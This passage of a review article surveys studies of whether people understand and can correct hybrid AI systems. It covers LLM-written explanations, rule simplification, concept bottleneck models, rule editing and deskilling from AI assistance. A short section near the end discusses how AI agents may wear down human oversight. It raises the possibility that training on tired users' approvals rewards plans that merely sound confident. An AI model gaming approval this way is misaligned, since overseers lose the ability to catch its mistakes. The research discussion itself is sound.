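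The researchers pre-registered their main analyses, committing to them in advance. They found no significant difference between the three groups on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The LLM explanations had no measurable benefit, and neither did the experts' explanations across the whole sample. With groups of this size, the trial would probably have detected a large effect but could easily have missed one smaller than about half a standard deviation.

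The researchers then looked for effects in subgroups, dividing participants by how well they had done on their first question. Among the 56 who had started well, those with expert explanations did better on circuits than those with LLM explanations or none. The differences were large, about one standard deviation. This fits the cognitive window, because the experts' explanations were brief and focused on the main decision, while the LLMs' were longer.

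But this result was exploratory. The researchers looked for it after the planned analyses had failed, and a new trial would have to confirm it. They found a benefit in the other two problems only by dividing the participants further. On lists, the benefit appeared among strong starters who read slowly. On water pipes, it appeared among strong starters who read quickly, and only on the difficult questions. If short explanations work better, it is odd that slow readers benefited in one case and quick readers in the other. The first question also seems to have come after the lessons, so the explanations could have affected who counted as a strong starter.

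The more useful finding is that high marks from the LLM judges did not lead to better learning, which is a serious problem for anyone who plans to select explanations automatically. The judges' criteria included depth and level of detail, which don't necessarily help a person who has a minute to learn a strategy. The trial can't show how closely marks and learning are related in general, because people studied only one LLM explanation per lesson, and all three explanations had scored well.

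Newer models have superseded every LLM in the trial. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the chosen explanations, and both also acted as judges, alongside o3-mini. Current models might write better explanations, especially if asked to be brief. They might also be better judges, but the only way to find out is to compare their scores with what people learn.

### What to leave out

If explanations should be short, someone has to decide what to cut. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, compared two ways of simplifying a rule. Here is a rule about an imaginary flower, in simplified notation:

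`scent if spiky and (water or mud) and head_larger_than_leaf`

The original version states separately that a flower needs water if it lives in water and that it needs water if it lives in mud. Clustering combines the two habitats into one condition, "water or mud". Removal deletes a condition that never affects the outcome in the cases considered. For example, if every flower in the collection is spiky, the explanation can leave out spikiness.

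For each of three subjects (flowers, mushrooms and cacti), participants saw two examples with explanations, then classified six new ones without help. The paper reports 99 participants, although the four groups add up to 97. Nineteen people saw the full explanations, 19 saw clustered ones, 15 saw ones with details removed, and 44 saw clustered ones with details removed.

Clustering improved accuracy compared with the full explanation, both alone (p = 0.009) and combined with removal (p = 0.016). Removal alone did not significantly improve accuracy. People who saw both changes also answered faster than those who saw the full explanation or the one with only clustering, which suggests that removal saves time. The accuracy result is fragile, however, because four groups allow six comparisons, and a standard correction for that number would raise even the smaller p-value to 0.054, just above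 the usual threshold of 0.05.

All the groups received some explanation, so the experiment compared explanations only with each other and could not measure the explanatory effect defined by the formula. It again showed that people are poor judges of how much an explanation has helped them. Participants given simplified explanations did better, but they felt no more confident and did not rate the explanations as more useful.

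Removing details also carries a risk that the experiment did not test. A detail that is irrelevant in one collection of cases may matter in another. If someone later brings in a flower without spikes, the original rule predicts no scent, but a person who learned the shortened rule will expect one. People who use a rule set for real decisions will eventually encounter such cases. Clustering is safer in this respect because it keeps all the conditions.

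### From small tasks to real rule sets

Readable rules seem most likely to produce comprehension when people could not easily have found the rule themselves and when applying it is easier than working out the answer from scratch. The rule also has to be short or broken into steps, and it helps if people already know the terms. Only one or two small trials support each of these conditions. Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg is an author of all five main studies, so independent replications would be valuable.

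The largest rule anyone had to learn in these trials had about seven clauses, whereas the software that An and colleagues describe drafted 1,467 rules from a single document. Reviewers would not try to memorise those rules, since they can look at each one while judging it, so in that respect the trials may make the task seem harder than it is. But reviewers also have to work out how rules affect each other, as with the Ryanair rule whose exceptions appeared much later in the policy. None of the trials measured how well people do this with a large rule set.

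The participants were students and online workers, and most of the tasks were games or invented facts. Specialists reading rules about their own field know the terms and may recognise a group of conditions as one familiar idea, so they should be able to manage longer rules, although none of these trials tested this. Invented facts have no reasons behind them, so the trials could not measure the kind of understanding that Clancey found missing from MYCIN's rules. Each trial tested people in a single session, so it could not show whether they could still apply the rule a month later.

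The participants also never had to decide whether a rule was right. The machine's rules were correct, and people scored well by applying them as written. A reviewer who applied a parental-leave rule with the wrong threshold as written would get full marks on the same test.

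## Can people correct a hybrid system through its concepts and rules?

A reviewer can correct a wrong threshold in a parental-leave rule by changing one symbol, but an engineer who finds a mistake in a neural network has no such symbol to change. Concept bottleneck models address this problem. A network first outputs values for a list of named concepts, and a second component makes the decision from those values alone.

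Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea and applied it to knee x-rays. Their network g takes an x-ray x and outputs ten concepts c, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A smaller network f then grades the arthritis, y:

c = g(x), y = f(c)

Because the x-ray can affect the grade only through c, a radiologist who sees a wrong concept value can replace it and run f again without changing either network. The drawback is that someone must label the concepts in the training pictures.

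### One correction, worked through

Suppose a model uses three concepts, each with a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and reports severe arthritis if this score is above zero:

score = 2 × bone_spur + 3 × narrow_joint + 1 × calcification − 3.5

The weights are invented. For one patient, the network misses the narrowed joint:

| | Bone spur | Narrow joint | Calcification | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
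| Network's values | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.8 | Not severe |
| After the radiologist's correction | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.6 | Severe |

One correction reverses the decision. Raising either of the other concepts to 1 would not have, since the score would have been −0.6 or −0.1. A radiologist who was 70 per cent sure about the joint could enter 0.7, which gives a score of 0.7 and the same verdict. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) proposes letting people express doubt this way. For the study, researchers asked real people how sure they were about the features of birds in photographs.

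In Koh's experiment, a program rather than a live radiologist made the corrections, replacing the network's values with stored labels, most of which came from a single radiologist. Replacing two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues thought this hinted that a radiologist and the model might do better together than either alone, but said that only careful studies with people could show it. They called the results of a similar test on bird photographs optimistic because they had assumed that experts never misidentify a feature.

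### Choosing which concept to ask about

The bird model has 112 concepts, too many for a person to check on every picture. The simplest way to choose which ones to check is to start with the most uncertain, the concept whose value is closest to 0.5. In the knee example, this method would select calcification, even though checking it cannot change the decision.

A better choice also considers how much each concept matters. If the network gives a concept the probability p and f gives it the weight w, the true value is 1 with probability p, which moves the score by w(1 − p), and 0 with probability 1 − p, which moves it by wp. So:

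expected change in score = 2 × p × (1 − p) × w

This comes to 0.96 for the narrow joint, 0.42 for calcification and 0.36 for the bone spur, so the radiologist would see the right question first. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defends choosing concepts by uncertainty alone, but its argument assumes that all concepts have about the same weight. Both methods also depend on the network's probabilities being realistic. If the network were confidently wrong about the joint, that question would appear lower on the list.

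Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several such methods, again with stored labels supplying the corrections. On the bird pictures, halving the error took 43 corrections when a program chose concepts at random and 12 when it chose the most uncertain ones. The advantage was smaller when one question covered a whole group of concepts, such as every possible wing colour. Halving the error then took corrections to 11 of the 28 groups when they were chosen at random and 7 when they were chosen by uncertainty. The grouped figures are probably the better guide to real use, since a person who sees a wing's colour doesn't need a separate question for each possibility.

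*Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) combines each concept's uncertainty and importance with an estimate of how reliably the person answering can judge it. This seems sensible because a blurred or hidden feature will often be difficult for both the network and the person.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

An accurate correction can still make the decision worse. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes this to what researchers call leakage. Training requires each value to predict its concept, but doesn't stop the value from carrying other information as well.

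Suppose the severity of arthritis also depends on a bone deformity that is not on the list of concepts. If g and f train together, g might learn to output 0.7 for calcification when the bone is deformed and 0.9 when it is not. A radiologist would read both values as "probably present", while f could use the difference to improve its grade. When the radiologist correctly confirms the calcification by entering 1, this erases the information about the deformity, and f may then give the wrong grade.

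Koh and colleagues saw something similar in a model they had trained with much more weight on predicting the grade than on predicting the concepts. It predicted the concepts less accurately, and replacing those predictions with the true values slightly increased the error in the grade.

One sign of leakage is that a model is more accurate than its concepts should allow. If perfect knowledge of the concepts would allow at most 80 per cent accuracy, and the model reaches 86, the other six points come from something else. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as this surplus, except in models whose designers deliberately added another route from the input to the decision. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), poor results after correction also indicate leakage, but good results do not rule it out.

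Designers can prevent some leakage by rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to f, although Shin and colleagues note that this lowers accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues instead add a training penalty for any information in a value that its concept does not determine.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage can be harmless and even useful, because real lists of concepts are usually incomplete. Several models that allow leakage respond to corrections at least as well as models with very little of it, as long as a correction does not erase the extra information. Some models preserve this information by representing each concept as a long list of numbers computed from the picture, so that a correction swaps one list for another. This is a good answer to the complaint that leakage always spoils corrections. It is less helpful to a person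 who wants to know why the model decided as it did, since they see the word "calcification" and cannot tell what else the numbers contain. A concept can also mean something entirely different from its name, as in a reasoning shortcut.

### What happens when real people make the corrections

Research papers often describe an experiment as "human intervention" when no human took part. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program looked up the correct class of each picture and inserted that class's leading concept into the model's description of it. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points, but the method depended on already having the correct answer. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) used stored labels to replace every wrong concept in a test on cancer images. Diagnosis improved by between 0.011 and 0.139 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the paper acknowledges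 that the test assumes someone already knows which concepts are wrong. Even corrections based on true labels can turn right predictions into wrong ones. In another test that used labels, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a mild adjustment of the concepts worked best because it balanced this harm against the benefit of fixing wrong predictions.

The largest study with real people is by Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*. They analysed 705 people recruited online, about half of whom judged whether emails were fraudulent while the rest told two species of sparrow apart. Everyone classified ten items. The model was right about eight of them, and it used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds. People's accuracy depended on how much help they had:

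| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

The differences among the three groups with help were not statistically significant for either task. But when the model was wrong about an email, people who could see the concepts but not change them were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the answer. So at least some of the benefit may come from reading the concepts rather than correcting them.

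People missed most of the wrong concepts, changing 22 per cent of them in the emails and 33 per cent in the bird pictures. They also changed some concepts that were already right, 9 per cent in the emails and 5 per cent in the bird pictures. At these rates, people would have changed more right concepts than wrong ones unless at least 29 per cent of the email concepts, or 13 per cent of the bird concepts, started out wrong. Some changes may have been experiments, and whether an email conveys time pressure is partly a matter of opinion. Still, a program that corrects concepts using stored labels makes none of these errors.

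About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86 per cent, just significantly higher than for people who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.049). This comparison is weak because the remaining people may have been more motivated, and nobody excluded the less motivated people from the other group. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference with the emails. That supports their case slightly, but effort may matter more when there is a clear feature to look for.

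Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten pictures of skin conditions. The model used 22 concepts and diagnosed seven of the ten pictures correctly. Seven participants changed concept values a total of 93 times, but only 14 of these changes altered the model's diagnosis. Participants who made changes were right 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for those who made none. The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit or a harmful effect.

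The specialists agreed with the model's first diagnosis less often on pictures where they changed a concept. Furby and colleagues suggest that making changes helped people judge how much to trust the model. But the disagreement may have come first, since people presumably change a concept when they already disagree with the diagnosis.

The same team studied 104 people, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack with advice from a model. Of the 52 who could change concepts, 23 did so, and they were not significantly more accurate than the others. About two-thirds of their changes were explorations, such as moving a slider back and forth to see what happened, rather than simple corrections. Across both studies, people's changes usually made the concepts more accurate, but the model's decisions mostly did not improve. The exception was a blackjack model that the researchers had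 deliberately weakened. Furby and colleagues think the models weighted the concepts differently from how people would, so a person can fix the concept they consider decisive and find that the model hardly uses it.

### Three and a half seconds per answer

Stored labels also don't show how long it takes a person to make corrections. *Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Color Health that works out which tests a cancer patient needs before treatment. An LLM reads the patient's records and answers questions such as whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. A physician can correct any answer, and written rules then determine the tests. In one case the LLM had decided that a patient was past menopause because she was over 50, and the physician changed this to "unknown".

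The study used old records from 100 patients, each at two stages of care. A primary care physician employed by the company reviewed 12,532 answers and changed 260 of them (2.1 per cent). Most of these changes were corrections, some dealt with oddities in the study's data, and a few (0.1 per cent of all answers) were the physician's own mistakes. The physician then changed 4.5 per cent of the recommended tests, often to fix an age or date that the LLM had miscalculated.

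For breast cancer, the physician took a median of 5.2 minutes to review about 89 answers per case, or some 3.5 seconds per answer. This is long enough to notice an implausible answer, but hardly long enough to read the passages from the record that the system cites as evidence. The study measured the system's performance by counting the physician's changes, so an error that the physician overlooked would have counted as a success. The figures therefore can't show what share of the errors the review caught. The study dates from early 2025, and current LLMs would probably make fewer errors.

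### Correcting the reason as well as the answer

A system sometimes gives the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, a network may recognise a bird by the grass behind it, and a person who can correct only the answer cannot point out this mistake. In explanatory interactive learning, the system gives a reason along with its answer, and the person can correct either.

Researchers have found several ways to feed such a correction into training, which Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2025), in *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation*, review. CAIPI, a method that Teso and Kersting published in 2019, turns the correction into new examples. If a person marks the grass as irrelevant, the program can make copies of the picture with different backgrounds and the same label. Schramowski and colleagues extended this in 2020 by letting people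 correct a map of the pixels that most influence the answer. Training can then penalise the network for using the wrong ones:

total loss = error on the examples + λ × influence of the marked pixels

This has the same form as the penalty for breaking a rule, and it also discourages the fault without ruling it out. In 2021 Stammer and colleagues moved the correction from pixels to concepts. Instead of marking pixels one picture at a time, a person could state a general rule, such as "ignore the colour", that can apply to every picture.

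All these methods train the network further, which Park and colleagues consider too slow for a robot that keeps encountering new objects in a factory. Their system learns to recognise toy trucks and stores corrections in a memory, where they take effect at once. At first, it has no information about which types of truck exist and recognises their parts poorly.

In each round, a teacher shows the system a truck and asks what kind it is. If the system wrongly calls it a dump truck, the teacher gives the right answer and asks for the reason. The system might point to part of the picture and reply that it thought this was a dumper, the tipping container on the back. What the teacher does next depends on the fault:

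- If the part is not a dumper, the teacher says so, and the system stores that piece of the picture as an example of what a dumper is not.
- If it is a dumper but container trucks have dumpers too, the teacher points this out and gives a rule about a part that does differ, such as the cabin.
- If the system cannot give a reason, the teacher supplies a rule, such as that dump trucks have dumpers.

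The system recognises parts by comparing them with its stored examples, so adding an example changes the next comparison without retraining. The rules go into a knowledge base, and the system combines them with what it detects. For example, detecting a dumper makes a dump truck more likely, though other evidence can outweigh it.

Park and colleagues compared the full system with one version that received only the right answers and another that received answers and rules but gave no reasons. They showed each version 120 trucks, in 30 different random sequences, and counted its mistakes. With four types of truck, the full system made the fewest mistakes and the version with only answers made the most.

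With five types, two of which differed only in their cabins, the results depended on how well the system recognised parts at the start. When it recognised 75 per cent of them correctly, adding rules without reasons led to more mistakes than giving answers alone. The rules were true, but they made the system rely on cabins, which it could not tell apart. Correcting its reasons fixed this by improving its recognition of parts, although the advantage over answers alone was small. When it already recognised 98 per cent of parts, correcting its reasons was not significantly better than adding rules alone.

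The teachers in Park and colleagues' experiment were programs that followed the script, and the system assumed that their rules were always correct. The comparison also counted trucks rather than the teacher's effort. A teacher who corrects reasons says more after each mistake, so part of the gain comes from more teaching. A person might still prefer to explain an error once rather than correct the same answer ten times, but only a trial with people could show this.

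### Editing a rule, or retraining the network

When a network's reasoning is at fault, its developers usually have to retrain it, often on additional data. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* notes that this commonly causes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses abilities it had learned. The paper proposes that a person query the trained network in formal logic and then state a constraint, for example that two people with the same risk should get the same outcome whatever group they belong to. Further training pushes the network towards satisfying the constraint. The person can read the constraint, but its effect is spread across the network's weights and may also change answers the person never asked about.

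Editing a written rule leaves the network alone, and its effects are much easier to trace. They can still be surprising. Suppose a hospital uses these three invented rules:

```
high_risk        if large_tumour or positive_nodes
order_scan       if high_risk and not pregnant
order_gene_test  if high_risk
```

A physician decides that patient A, who has a large tumour but no cancer in the lymph nodes, does not need a scan. To correct this, the physician deletes `large_tumour` from the first rule:

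| Patient | Large tumour | Positive nodes | Pregnant | Tests before the edit | Tests after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | Scan, gene test | None |
| B | No | Yes | No | Scan, gene test | Scan, gene test |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | Gene test | None |

The edit removed the unwanted scan, but it also removed the gene test for patients A and C. Changing `high_risk` to `positive_nodes` in the second rule would have removed only the scan. Before accepting the edit, the software could have listed every rule that uses `high_risk` and rerun stored cases, as MYCIN's builders did. Developers can also rerun old cases on a retrained network, but they have no list of rules to check for other effects.

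In a large rule set, editing one rule may affect a rule that belongs to somebody else. Al-Dajani and colleagues' system lets a hospital place its own rules on top of national guidelines, and the hospital's rules take precedence if the two conflict. They warn that a rule higher up may unintentionally override part of one below it. They recommend keeping each set of rules narrow, covering breast cancer rather than all cancers, for example, and suggest that future versions could detect such conflicts. They did not measure how often the problem occurs. Software can compare recommendations for stored cases before and after an edit to find which ones changed, but someone who knows the medicine has to decide which changes the hospital wanted.

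## Do people understand less when they no longer build the knowledge themselves?

A hospital that edits its rules needs someone who knows enough medicine to tell a good edit from a bad one. The people who built MYCIN and other expert systems believed that they and their experts had learned a good deal from writing rules. If they were right, a physician who only approves rules drafted by an LLM may understand them less well than one who helps write them.

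A direct test would start with two groups who know equally little about a subject. One group writes a set of rules from source documents, while the other reviews and corrects a machine's draft of the same rules. A week later, both groups answer questions about new cases without looking at the rules. Then:

building effect = mean score of the people who wrote the rules − mean score of the people who reviewed the draft

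Reviewing is usually quicker, so the writers would also have spent more hours on the subject. Some of their advantage might disappear if the reviewers spent as long on it. The choice of questions also matters, because writers might be no better at applying a rule but much better at explaining the reason for it or noticing that it lacks a condition.

The evidence below is indirect. It comes from students who built expert systems, programmers who learned with or without an AI assistant, and doctors who had become used to working with one.

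### Students as knowledge engineers

In the 1980s, some teachers began asking students to build small expert systems, hoping the students would learn from the work, as professional builders said they had. In one project, junior high school students built a program that identified trees from descriptions of their shape.

Writing the rules could teach a student botany. A student who writes `pine if needles` will see the program misclassify a fir as a pine. To fix the rule, the student has to look at both trees again and notice that pine needles grow in bundles and fir needles grow singly. A student who receives the finished rule, `pine if needles and bundled`, can agree with it without knowing what the second condition is for.

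The people who ran the tree project observed that the students mastered the material and enjoyed the work. But these observations can't show whether the students would have learned less from ordinary lessons, let alone from checking somebody else's rules.

Later work leaves the same gap. Collins and Knoetze (2014), in *Information communication technology in the form of an expert system shell*, argue that students who build expert systems have to demonstrate an expert's reasoning. They offer principles for designing a course on building these systems, including that students should first design the system on paper, but they do not measure what students learn.

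*Transfer Effects of Semantic Networks on Expert Systems* (Marra and Jonassen, 2002) compared students who drew a semantic network, a map of concepts joined by named relations, before building an expert system with a control group who built one without drawing a network first. The students who drew networks wrote significantly more rules, and more types of rule, but other measures of the systems' complexity did not differ significantly. Because both groups built expert systems, the experiment did not test the effect of building itself. It also measured the programs rather than the students' understanding. Students who wrote more rules may have understood the subject better, or may just have written longer programs.

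All this makes it plausible that people learn something by building a knowledge base, but it's very weak evidence that they learn more by building one than by reviewing one. In the tree example, the student learns by discovering that the rule fails on a fir and working out why. A reviewer who runs a machine's draft on awkward cases could learn the same way.

### Programmers with an assistant

A randomised trial of programmers provides much better evidence, though on a slightly different question. Like the rules in a hybrid system, program code is formal text with an exact meaning, and an LLM can draft it for a person to read, run and correct.

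For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least once a week. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution to either task. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on finding faults, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

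The people with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average (p = 0.01), a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The paper calls this a 17 per cent difference, but 4.15 is 15 per cent of 27. They were not significantly faster (p = 0.39), partly because some of them spent several minutes composing questions. All of them finished, while four of the 26 people without the assistant ran out of time on the second task.

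The gap between the groups was largest on questions about finding faults and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but their explanation is plausible. People without the assistant ran into more errors and had to solve them alone. The result is worrying for plans that rely on human reviewers, whose main job is to find faults.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns:

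| What people did with the assistant | People | Mean time (minutes) | Mean quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

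The 24 people in the table averaged about 51 per cent. The group without an assistant did some 15 points better, so it must have averaged around 66 per cent, about the same as the people who asked only about concepts. The two people who let the assistant write the code and then questioned it did best. They behaved most like conscientious reviewers, while those who only had it write code behaved like reviewers who approve everything.

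This suggests that the effort people put into understanding a result may matter more than whether they wrote it, but two people are far too few to establish that. The participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may already have been more able or more curious. Shen and Tamkin also divided the patterns into high-scoring and low-scoring after seeing the scores, which tends to exaggerate the contrast when groups are this small.

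The main result is more solid because people were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. The groups still differed slightly, as six people in the group without the assistant got full marks on a short test of related knowledge beforehand, compared with three in the group with it. Adjusting for how quickly people completed a warm-up task barely changed the result.

The trial did not test reviewing as a job. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as they could and paid a flat fee, whereas a company employs a reviewer to find mistakes. The trial therefore shows that people learn less when they can hand over the work and have good reason to do so. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what people remembered later. GPT-4o is an old model, but it could already do both tasks, so a better one would probably not have helped people learn more. Shen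 and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with AI agents, because people need to write fewer questions.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looked for similar effects over a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers looked for signs in the practice records that people were using AI in place of practice. Stronger signs were associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among users who had been on teams for two elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of these contests, a larger increase in these signs was associated with better performance without AI.

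The researchers think the elite contests, which ban AI, select people who use it to support their practice and exclude those who use it as a substitute. This is possible, but they inferred AI use from practice records and did not assign it at random, so strong programmers may just practise differently. The study and the smaller trial both indicate that the way people use AI probably matters, but the study does not show which way causes more learning.

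### Doctors who had become used to AI

Failing to acquire a skill is different from losing one. The best-known evidence of loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648).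 The 95 per cent confidence interval for this fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference, but other things may have changed over the six months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in this study, and lists seasonal variation and a changing mix of patients among the possible explanations. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may have missed mainly less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas were too rare for this to be certain.

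A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Share of examinations that found something | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
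|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (any adenoma) | 28.4% | Not part of the main comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it, but neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. The less experienced doctors' average was higher at the end than at the start, mostly because the three with the lowest initial rates did few examinations in the last phase. When Pedersen and colleagues accounted for who did each examination, almost none of the gain remained.

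The Norwegian trial does not refute the Polish study either. Its result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, close to the Polish figure. If the Polish doctors mainly missed very small adenomas, a count of larger polyps would not show it. The Polish doctors also still had AI on other days, while in Norway the researchers took it away. Doctors who expect to have the software back soon may search less carefully without it, even if they have lost no skill.

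Other publications leave the question open. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on skill loss inconsistent, which seems fair. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and others as a reassuring signal. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. Trainees detected more adenomas while using the software, but the review names their later performance without it as the priority for research.

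These studies are further from rule writing than the programming trial is, because spotting a polyp is a visual skill and the doctors had no rules to write or review. The closest equivalent in a hybrid system is the radiologist checking whether a network was right about a narrowed joint. If using the network made radiologists worse at reading x-rays, their corrections would get worse too. But the colonoscopy results provide almost no evidence about whether people understand the rules they approve.

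### Does overseeing a machine make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make the broadest claim about such losses in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They write about AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, and summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer".

In a 1983 paper, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". When a machine handles the routine cases, its operator gets less practice and so is least prepared for the rare cases where the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues build on this paper and argue that AI agents make the problem worse. An agent produces more text than its user can read and repeatedly needs permission to continue, so the user begins to approve without looking. Over time, users also lose the knowledge of the task needed to recognise a mistake.

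They add that this may also affect the machine. Developers often train models on people's reactions and may treat approval as a sign of success. If tired people approve any plan that sounds confident, training could reward plans for sounding confident, which would make them even harder to oversee.

The paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. Much of the research it cites is about attention, including how people tire of approving requests. Tired people may recover after a break, but people who have forgotten how to do the task need retraining, and people who never learned it need teaching. The slogan covers all three problems, and the evidence for each differs. Shen and Tamkin's trial supports the claim that novices learn less. Evidence that experts lose skills is mixed, at least in colonoscopy. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who write essays with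 LLMs have reduced connectivity between brain regions, but this doesn't establish that they will be worse at judging an essay.

They answer several objections, including that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and asks the person to authorise them as it works. This is a good reply for agents, but it also suggests that the problem is milder for many hybrid systems. A drafted rule set doesn't change during review, so a reviewer can read a rule twice, look up its source and come back the next day.

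A written knowledge base also keeps some knowledge that people forget. If every physician in a hospital forgot when to order a scan, the rule would still be there. The reasons for a rule are easier to lose, because rules often leave them out. Clancey's group could ask the people who wrote MYCIN's rules why the rules had the conditions they did. If an LLM wrote a rule, there may be no one to ask. The rule's source document may explain it, but otherwise someone has to work out the reason from their own knowledge of the subject.

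Several remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose would help maintain such knowledge. People would regularly do the underlying task without AI and, when using AI, would record their own view before seeing its output. Their employer would occasionally plant a known error to see whether they caught it. In a company that uses machine-drafted rules, reviewers might write a few rules from the source document themselves and compare them with the machine's version. This would take time, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. They also suggest combining several measures, since no single one is likely to be enough.

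Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Position* as a "Capability–Comprehension Gap", in which people's results improve with AI's help while their own understanding gets worse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) concludes that organisations will have to pay for training to keep overseers competent. Any estimate of how much labour machine-written knowledge saves should include that cost.

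### The case for letting machines build

There are good reasons not to return to entering knowledge by hand. It was slow, and it did not guarantee understanding. The physicians Clancey's team questioned often could not justify the rules they followed.

Only the people who build a knowledge base also learn from building it. A small group wrote MYCIN's rules, and everyone else could only read them. If LLMs make it easy to draft a rule set, far more organisations can have one, each with its own reviewers. More people might then study such rules than before, even if each learned less than a builder would have.

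People could also spend the time they save on harder questions. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that the best human scientists create new spaces of possibility, as Newton did when he explained the motions of the heavens and objects on Earth with one theory. Machines could then do much of the exploring within those spaces. The paper also warns against producing papers without understanding them and handing over judgement without noticing. There is little evidence so far about how people use the time they save. In the programming trial, the assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average.

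A more radical objection is that people may not need to understand everything machines discover. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) raises the possibility that AI will develop mathematics it can share with other AI systems but can't explain to people, so insisting on human understanding might slow progress. The paper does not adopt this view, arguing that people need explanations to direct research and that a model that predicts without explaining is harder to test and supervise.

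That defence treats understanding as a means to something else. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) instead treats lasting, shared human understanding as one of the aims of science. On this view, people should continue to take part even if machines do every scientific task better, because science is one of the ways humanity learns to understand and govern its world. Experiments can show what people give up when they delegate, but they can't settle whether understanding is worth having for its own sake.

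People can keep some skills and outsource others. Scientific American quotes Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, who hopes that awareness of skill loss will make people consider which to keep. In a hybrid system, typing out rules in formal notation seems a good candidate for outsourcing, but knowing why a rule has its conditions seems worth keeping, at least for whoever has to change the rule.

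### Can the machine teach?

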